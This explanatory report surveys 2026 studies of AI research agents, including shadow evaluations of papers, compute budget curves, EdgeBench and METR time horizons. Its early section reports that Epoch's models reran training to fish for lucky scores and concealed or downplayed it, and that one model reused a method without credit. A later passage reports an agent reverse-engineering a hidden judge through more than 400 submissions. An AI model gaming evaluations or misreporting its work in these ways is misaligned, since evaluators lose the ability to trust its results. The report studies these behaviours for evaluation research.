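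Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. On average, the best of ten runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean, even if the method does nothing. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns.

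The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail but said little about the earlier methods behind them. A faulty Lean proof fails to compile, whatever its author writes about it, but Epoch's researchers had to check every result here themselves, which offsets some of the labour the models save.

By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT‑6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result, so the models struggled to make the idea work even when they had access to it.

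The test has only one target, SDPO, and it is a demanding one because SDPO worked well enough to publish and most ideas that human researchers try do not. The results show that the models fell well short of a good human result, but they do not show how the models compare with a typical researcher given the same question and budget.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement more directly. They gave an agent the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and had it write its own paper on each. The original authors then graded the agent's papers. In this method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

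One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, and how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data these models are suited to. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for model calls, a separate budget for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the web.

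The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the evaluators' eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would instead get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

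The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly motivated and the writing almost impossible to follow. The agents' initial hypotheses had been close to the authors' first ideas, so the agents' work differed from the authors' mainly in the steps that followed.

The agents tested ambitious hypotheses on small, often handmade datasets and dropped them when no effect appeared. An experiment that is too small will usually miss a real effect. If a method raises a score by 0.3 standard deviations, for example, a standard test with 20 cases in each group would detect the improvement only about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 175 cases per group. An agent that treats a small negative test as final will therefore discard many good ideas. These agents tested their most original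 ideas first, so they were left with their weakest.

Both agents also stopped exploring early. The one on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much remained and had instructions to use it. More time or money alone would probably not have helped much.

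A subagent that saw only the paper reviewed the agents' drafts across fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. When a more lenient outside tool recommended acceptance, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

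Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In the personas project, the agent's comparison of its method with a rival that had the same training budget overturned the paper's main claim. Epoch's task set a score to beat, which may have made its models more likely to inflate their scores, but the two studies also used different models.

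The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' self-reviews had reached similar conclusions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them anyway. A bigger weakness is that two papers can't represent all AI research. Some of it consists of improving results on a known measure, which agents already do well.

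### METR's judgement tasks

METR included judgement in its November update on what models can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These arguments may be the set of rated conceptual arguments that METR had used in September to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Scoring an argument resembles a reviewer's job, so a model that does it poorly would also be limited in how well it can supervise its own research.

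Reports about the evaluation designs seem to conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-made designs useful. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

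These statements are compatible because one is about whether METR's staff got anything they would want to use, and the other is a grade for the quality of the work. A design can be competent enough to pass and still measure nothing that METR needs to know. Most likely, the best designs went from poor to barely acceptable within a year without becoming useful. The size of that improvement depends on METR's standard for a passing grade, which the article doesn't explain.

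### Five hundred days as a chief executive

A simulated company can provide an exact score, but only after a long series of decisions. In the benchmark CEO-Bench, an agent runs a simulated startup for 500 days. The agent begins with $1 million and controls pricing, marketing, budgets and much else by writing Python code. The business data are noisy, the market changes, and a decision may not affect the company's cash until much later.

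The strongest agents wrote sophisticated programs to forecast lost customers, the timing of bills and future cash. Yet most models lost money, and only Claude Fable 5, GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than they started with. A program that followed fixed rules beat all three. Good analysis evidently did not guarantee good strategy in the models tested, though these three now have successors.

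Unlike the research tests, CEO-Bench produces an unambiguous number, the final balance, and its simulation can run thousands of times, so developers could train models on this kind of task. For comparison, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Rapid progress at running a simulated company would show that models can learn to handle delayed feedback, but it would be weaker evidence about work that never produces a clear score.

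### OpenAI's evidence from its own staff

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes the industry at the end of November in the same way, but notes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects.

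OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Newsroom America adds that OpenAI's models did worse on work assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

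By comparison, the best public models succeed about half the time on checkable METR tasks that take people up to 27 hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the tasks differ and an employee who knows a project would finish it faster than METR's contractors. But the choice of people alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

Judgement may not explain the whole gap, because agents also fail on inference software, which tests and a timer can check. They may have trouble with it because the systems are large and unusual, or because the engineers have not written down important requirements.

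### A lasting bottleneck?

Some people conclude that judgement will hold models back for a long time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can handle with 80% reliability on benchmarks and inside companies. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which would be surprising if real work were only a few months behind benchmarks.

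The comparison has two weaknesses. Naam estimated the benchmark lengths partly from models' scores on another index, and people may give agents harder work as the agents improve. For example, a company's two-hour tasks might be 80% routine and 20% difficult. If its agents complete 80% of the routine tasks and 20% of the difficult ones, their overall success rate is 68%. If a better model completes 95% of the routine tasks and 50% of the difficult ones, and employees therefore make 60% of the tasks difficult, the overall rate is still 68%. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, but nobody has shown how much of Naam's gap this explains.

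Models' apparent lack of originality is another argument for a lasting bottleneck. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several recent models try to improve a score in a machine-learning task without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best combinations resembled techniques in the literature. Epoch and *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* found similar results. However, many of the proofs in mathematics also combined known ideas and still settled famous questions. It is easier to recognise that a combination is valuable when a proof confirms that it works.

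Training a model to have better judgement may require a better grader. A model can learn to exploit the mistakes of another model that grades it, as DeepSeek's experience with helpfulness scores suggests. Human experts are harder to fool but could not grade millions of research projects.

### Or a lag of some months?

Work that can't be checked reliably now may become checkable later, as proofs did. DeepSeek could not grade proofs reliably when it trained R1, but ten months later it had a verifier that could. The same could happen with research papers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that their AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the experts, might provide a way to grade them. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Testing the reviewers on strong papers too would show whether they accept good work.

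Companies already report delegating more decisions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its work with Claude. That percentage doesn't show how much judgement was delegated, because some decisions matter more than others. If a project involves 1,000 decisions and people make 5% of them, those 50 could include what to study and whether to believe the result. OpenAI said in July that Sol had trained its smaller Luna model. Kirgis and colleagues note that this is missing from the 81-page technical document for the release.

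Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed with no observed bottleneck. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress could also speed up while people still make the important choices, if agents do the rest of the work faster.

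Comparisons of different models on the same test are more direct evidence:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Why the comparison is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation design | Clearly below the bar, a year earlier | Borderline above the bar, with Opus 5.5 | Staff still found no design useful |
| Epoch's training method | 15% of the human gain, with GPT‑5.6 Sol | Higher, with GPT‑6 Astra | Astra probably knew the human method |
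| Kirgis and colleagues' paper question | Rejection, with Opus 4.8 | Nearly all the same failures, with GPT‑5.6 Sol | One question, and a different harness |

METR's comparison is the cleanest of the three and shows improvement. Epoch's can't distinguish better research skills from memory. Kirgis and colleagues designed theirs to test whether the harness had caused the failures, not to measure progress over time. Owen and Bye think recent models score far better on their test than models from a year ago would have.

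Prime Intellect's experiment adds some support for the view that at least part of research judgement improves with the model. Some models were clearly better than others at choosing experiments, carrying them out carefully and interpreting noisy results. A limit common to all models would be more plausible if they were all equally poor at these things.

The evidence therefore points to improvement rather than a fixed limit, but it does not establish how long any lag is. To measure a lag, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same judgement task and grade the results to the same standard. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT‑5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

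## How results grow with the computation spent

The benefit of extra computation depends on the task, the model and what the harness lets the agent do with it. On many tasks, a model that fails with one million tokens can succeed with ten million. But a larger budget would hardly have helped one of the agents that wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues, because it declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

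### Reading a budget curve

A budget curve shows how a model's score on a benchmark changes as it spends more tokens or time. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal steps multiply the budget by the same factor. Researchers can run the agent once with a large budget and record when it first reaches a correct answer, instead of running a separate test for each budget. If that happens after 4 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at every smaller budget and as a success at every larger one. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way if it had been told its budget was smaller.

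Each run's score is its best result so far, so the score can't fall as the run spends more computation. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

Suppose model A solves 30% of a benchmark with 1 million tokens per task and 34% with 100 million, while model B solves 25% and 60% at the same budgets. A leads by 5 percentage points at 1 million tokens, but B leads by 26 at 100 million. A reader who sees only the results at 1 million would badly underestimate B.

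### Longer runs, more submissions and more attempts

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured budget curves on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT‑5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.4, on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, which cover cybersecurity, they reused data from their employer, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which brought the total to 12 models.

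On the five main benchmarks, agents had budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run and could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A run ended early if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

The table shows the average gains in percentage points (or, for HealthBench's larger budget, points on its own scale):

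| Benchmark | Usual and extended budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Resubmitting answers | Ten attempts sharing one budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million, 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
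| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

These gains overlap, since a longer run also leaves room for more submissions, so they can't be added together.

The two software benchmarks gained little from a larger budget because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both results can hold if most of the improvement comes before the usual upper limits. Any claim about the effect of ten times the computation should therefore state the starting budget.

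Resubmission helped on every benchmark, but the scoring was generous because it credited a run if any of its answers was right, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and didn't fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro.

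Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. In ordinary use, software tests can provide such feedback, but there may be no one to provide it when nobody knows the answer to a question.

Many runs ended before using all their available tokens. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks stopped because the agent kept repeating an answer. The flat part of a curve can therefore mean that the agent had stopped producing new answers under this harness, and a different harness might have led it to produce more.

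The last column of the table compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. It uses pass@k, so it assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they needed at least 23 million tokens, because an attempt too short to finish the job is worthless. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT‑5.2, GPT‑5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though the test had only 12 problems.

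### Longer tasks need more tokens

To find out how much computation a task requires, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any agent on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks of its own. The number of tokens rose with the time a skilled person would need, roughly as

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if a is 1, and about five times as many if a is 0.7.

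AISI also estimates that a one-minute task takes roughly thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. These estimates rise much faster than the formula, which allows at most a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour. One possible reason is that the data include only tasks that some agent solved. They leave out long tasks that need more tokens than any agent had, which would make the measured exponent too low. AISI says its detailed analysis is forthcoming. So far it has tested the relationship only in software and cybersecurity, and the results varied a lot between tasks.

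A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. A separate exercise, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert work.

### Why newer models gain more

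AISI estimated models' 80% time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models at the time, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Models also appear to improve faster over time at the higher budget, where AISI's trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper.

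McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between model generations into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, *reliability* is how often it solves those tasks, and *efficiency* is how few tokens it writes to do so. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, were more reliable on all but HealthBench, and were more efficient on only four.

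Newer models thus gain more from a large compute budget mainly because they can use it to find solutions that older models don't find at all. On FrontierMath, the curves of the two oldest models flattened first, while those of later models generally kept rising. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### A curve fitted to 134 tasks

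If results grew with computation according to a known formula, evaluators could estimate the result of a large run from a smaller one. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a formula, based on about 38,000 hours of agent work. The benchmark, from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average.

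Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT‑5.5, each had three 12-hour runs per task. The agent could test its work locally and submit it to a hidden judge that returned a score or other feedback. If the agent stopped early, the harness usually made it continue.

On a single task, scores often stayed flat for hours and then jumped. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed a smooth curve:

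S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here t is the elapsed time and S(t) is the average score. S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β determines how steeply it rises.

Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. Solving the equation for these three scores gives a ceiling of about 54.3 points, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. The equation then predicts 51.3 points after 12 hours, which is exactly what Opus scored. It predicts 52.8 after 24 hours, a gain of only about 1.5 points over the 12-hour score, compared with the 6.7 points gained between two hours and four.

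Under the formula, the ratio of points gained to points still missing is S/(S_max − S) = (t/t_mid)^β, so each doubling of the time multiplies this ratio by 2^β, or about 2.1 for Opus. Opus had about 2.6 points for every point it still lacked after two hours, and about 5.3 after four hours.

For all five models, the curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score over time. Zhu and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest, with a typical error below one point. This forecast is useful, but it is a weak test of the curve because scores change slowly by then. Opus gained only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12, so a forecast of no further progress would have been off by about three points at most. The curve also fitted runs of 28 and 72 hours well, though these covered fewer tasks and models.

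The data support a curve that flattens more strongly than they support this particular formula. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the proposed one. A straight line against the logarithm of time fit much worse, with an error of 0.717.

Zhu and colleagues prefer their formula because they can derive it from a simple picture of learning, in which completing parts of a task makes the rest easier. For example, a working program makes it possible to find the next bug. If x is the share of the attainable score already gained, the rate of progress is then proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is slow at first, when there is little to build on, and again near the end, when little is left to gain. To obtain a curve in the logarithm of time, they also assume that the amount of searching grows exponentially with difficulty.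 They acknowledge that the formula can fail if tasks have strong bottlenecks or differ too much in speed, and that longer runs may raise the attainable score by opening up new approaches.

An agent can also raise its score by learning about the judge. While developing a task about fluid flow around a cylinder, Zhu and colleagues saw an agent make more than 400 submissions and use the reported errors to reconstruct the hidden answers. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission based on physics scored 0.165. They revised or removed the tasks where they found such loopholes.

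### The effect of summaries

McFadyen and colleagues used compaction in all of their main runs, summarising the context once it passed 130,000 tokens. Their results therefore can't show how much compaction contributed.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) varied when and how one harness summarised the context on three long benchmarks. Summarising earlier made no measurable difference for two models with million-token context windows. GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse with earlier summaries on one benchmark and probably on a second. No method beat having the model write its own summary, and methods that discarded more text lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points.

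The title refers to an explanation for the small effect. In these benchmarks, the goal stays fixed and progress is saved on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out, though not a restriction that a user mentioned once in conversation and nobody wrote down.

*EdgeBench* also saves the agent's files, but in its tests a larger context window did help. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. An agent that has made many submissions may benefit from seeing the feedback on all of them, which its files might not contain.

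Summaries can also lower the cost of extra attempts. According to *CliffCompaction* (2026), three runs of the Kimi K2.6 model on Terminal-Bench scored 4.8 points more than one run but cost three times as much, $91.65. With the paper's compaction method, three runs cost $58.01.

### When agents stop before the budget does

A curve can also flatten because the agents stop before their time runs out. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent ended the run itself before the limit. GPT‑5.5 typically used only 21% of its time. Kirgis and colleagues note that on another benchmark, PostTrainBench, testers had to prompt GPT‑5.5 by hand each time it stopped.

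The average gain per hour equals the share of runs still working multiplied by the average hourly gain of those runs. Between the early and late parts of the AutoLab runs, the rate of improvement fell to about a ninth, while the share still working fell from 81% to 44%. On a logarithmic scale, early stopping accounts for 28% of the slowdown, and slower progress in the runs that continued accounts for the rest.

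Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT‑5.5 came sixth and seventh out of seven in improvement over the full time allowed, but first and second in improvement per hour of actual work. The per-hour ranking favours models that quit early, as these two did, because improvement slows in the later hours. The two still ranked first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period.

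Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Similar runs that continued gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline. Zheng and colleagues calculated from the recorded runs that the average score would have been 4.4 points higher if the harness had started a fresh run whenever an agent quit and kept the best result. Restarting agents that were still working but had stopped improving did no better than simpler ways of dividing the time. After a long stretch without improvement, the next improvement was less likely to come soon, but it was no smaller.

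### A reference line for repeated sampling

Even an agent that learns nothing will improve its best score if it keeps trying, because it gets more chances to be lucky. To show that an agent is using its time well, researchers need to know how much improvement luck alone would produce.

Suppose every attempt at a task draws a score independently from the same distribution, and ties never occur. One competitor makes m attempts, another makes n, and each keeps its best. The highest of all m + n scores is equally likely to come from any of the attempts, so the first competitor wins with probability

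m / (m + n).

Whatever the distribution of scores, a competitor with twice as many attempts as its rival wins two times out of three, and one with ten times as many wins about 91% of the time.

Rating systems such as Elo, which chess players use, turn win rates into a single scale. In the underlying Bradley–Terry model, competitors with ratings θ₁ and θ₂ meet, and the first wins with probability

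e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂).

The two expressions agree if θ₁ = log m + c and θ₂ = log n + c, where c is any constant. So if every attempt uses the same amount of computation, the rating of repeated sampling rises linearly with the logarithm of the total computation. On the usual Elo scale, each doubling of computation adds about 120 points.

An agent whose rating rises faster than this line is gaining more than it would from independent attempts. An agent whose rating rises more slowly would do better to start over. Ratings also avoid a problem with raw scores, where a gain of 0.01 near the record may be harder to achieve than a gain of 1 at the start.

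Comparisons with the line can mislead at both ends. At the low end, a run may take an hour to produce its first working program, and its rating then rises sharply even if the agent learns nothing. At the high end, several attempts may tie at the best possible score, so even pure repeated sampling falls below the line.

### Two weeks of people against a day of agents

In June 2026, researchers applied this test to AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, a two-week programming contest from 2022. Contestants wrote programs that added points to a grid. Each new point had to form a rectangle with three existing ones, and points farther from the centre were worth more. Nobody knows the best possible score, so there was always room to improve.

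The researchers recreated the contest for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.5 and gave each model five 24-hour runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The agents saw their scores and could revise their programs. If an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed its session. For comparison, they used the score histories of the people who finished in the top 10 and the top 50 of the original contest, which took place before modern coding agents were widely available.

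The agents improved quickly in the first few hours, but by the end of the day their ratings had levelled off and were rising more slowly than the line for repeated sampling. The people improved more slowly at first but kept going for days. Over that time their ratings rose faster than the line, and they finished far ahead of the agents.

A flat rating is a stronger sign of stagnation than a flat score, because an agent that keeps finding tiny improvements would still win more of its comparisons. In *EdgeBench*, the average score rises more and more slowly. In the contest, later versions of the agents' work seldom beat earlier ones by more than luck could explain.

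The researchers concluded that people are still much better at adapting during long work. The contest supports this for the two models on that task, but the result may not generalise far. The agents had only one day, so it is unknown what they would have done in the other thirteen days. Progress on individual *EdgeBench* tasks often plateaued for a long time before a sudden gain, and a rating based on five runs could miss a rare breakthrough.

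The comparison also favours the humans because the researchers selected contestants by their final rank, which leaves out everyone who got stuck on the second day. They did not select among the agents' five runs. A fairer comparison would include typical contestants or take only the best of many agent runs. However, the contest was four years old, so the models may have seen discussions of it during training, which would have helped them.

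### Do later models change the result?

On broader sets of tasks, long runs do beat repeated sampling, up to at least 12 hours. Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six two-hour runs. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the six shorter runs averaged 36.1. Two hours may be too short for some of these tasks, so fewer and longer restarts might have narrowed the gap. But Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency across several models. They calculated that abandoning a working run after a tenth of its time and giving the remaining time to a fresh run lowered the score by more than five points.

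These results are consistent with the contest, where agents also improved fast at first. Zheng and colleagues cite a follow-up in which the same researchers found that the gains from continuing a long session eventually fall below those from independent attempts. That point probably comes later with newer models, since McFadyen and colleagues found that these get more out of a single long attempt.

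Neither the contest nor *EdgeBench* included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT‑6.2 Astra. OpenAI's agents took about 50 hours to solve the Euler problem, so important results can come after the first day, but those agents worked as a large team and used an unreleased model. To find out whether a single current agent's results still level off within a day, researchers would have to rerun the contest and let it continue for the full two weeks.

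## How the length of tasks that models finish has grown

Budget curves show how much one model gains from extra computation. Models released years apart are harder to compare, because on most benchmarks the older ones solve almost nothing and the newer ones almost everything. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by using tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than a working day.

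### From human timings to a horizon

METR calculates a model's horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled people with an average of about five years' experience attempt each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours.
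2. The model attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs that got the score without doing the work.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve, which is a logistic function:

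log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here t is the human time, p is the chance of success, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. A higher α means a stronger model, and a higher β means that the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model has α = 4.74 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^7.9, or about four hours. Its predicted chance of success is 77% on a one-hour task, 35% on an eight-hour task and 23% on a sixteen-hour task. An 80% chance corresponds to odds of 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((4.74 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 48 minutes. This is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

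The gap is this wide because how long a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. GPT‑5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks short enough that there are few it always fails.

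The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends on how its success rate is assumed to fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considers the assumption that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Under this assumption, the success rate of a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would halve with every additional four hours, and its 80% horizon would be about 77 minutes.

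METR's 80% figures are also less reliable than its 50% ones. Two numbers, α and β, determine the whole fitted curve, so getting better at very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model is no worse at short tasks. METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% figures are off by an order of magnitude.

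### From minutes to days

METR introduced the method in a March 2025 paper, which used 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* presented a revised suite of 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or longer, up from 14. The revision changed the estimates for individual models. For example, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) mentions a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and the revised suite gave 5 hours and 20 minutes.

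The table shows some results from the revised suite. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
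| GPT‑5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The later figures are probably somewhat too high. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR 2026, note on modelling assumptions).

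In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks. At this rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a factor of 3.3 at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. Starting from 27 hours, they would reach about 270 hours after a year at the faster rate and about 89 hours at the slower one.

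The rise from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is compatible with the figure of 3.6 months, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks and a trend line is fitted to all the models, not just the first and last.

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure is close to the original forecast, although the new tasks may be harder than old tasks of the same length.

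### What "a work week" means

The Information's article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT‑6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A horizon of 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days, and it means the models finish tasks of that length half the time. If the newest models' curves are as steep as the one in the example above, their 80% horizon is about five and a half hours. These horizons measure how long a newcomer to the project would need, not how long the agent runs.

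Press reports have also understated the change to 3.6 months. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The March 2025 paper's headline estimate was a doubling every seven months, and four months was only a possible faster pace for 2024.

A horizon also does not measure the share of jobs a model can do. An accountant might do twenty tasks in a day, none longer than an hour. A model with a 27-hour horizon could still fail at many of them, because they involve phoning a client or remembering what the client said last year. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

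### Few long tasks, and few people timed on them

The January suite's most serious weakness is in its longest tasks, which are needed to measure the newest models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and relied on estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks in the whole suite as lacking valid timings.

The suite also became too easy. It had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model fails at so few tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops below half, and the estimate depends on a handful of tasks whose lengths are mostly guesses. This is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

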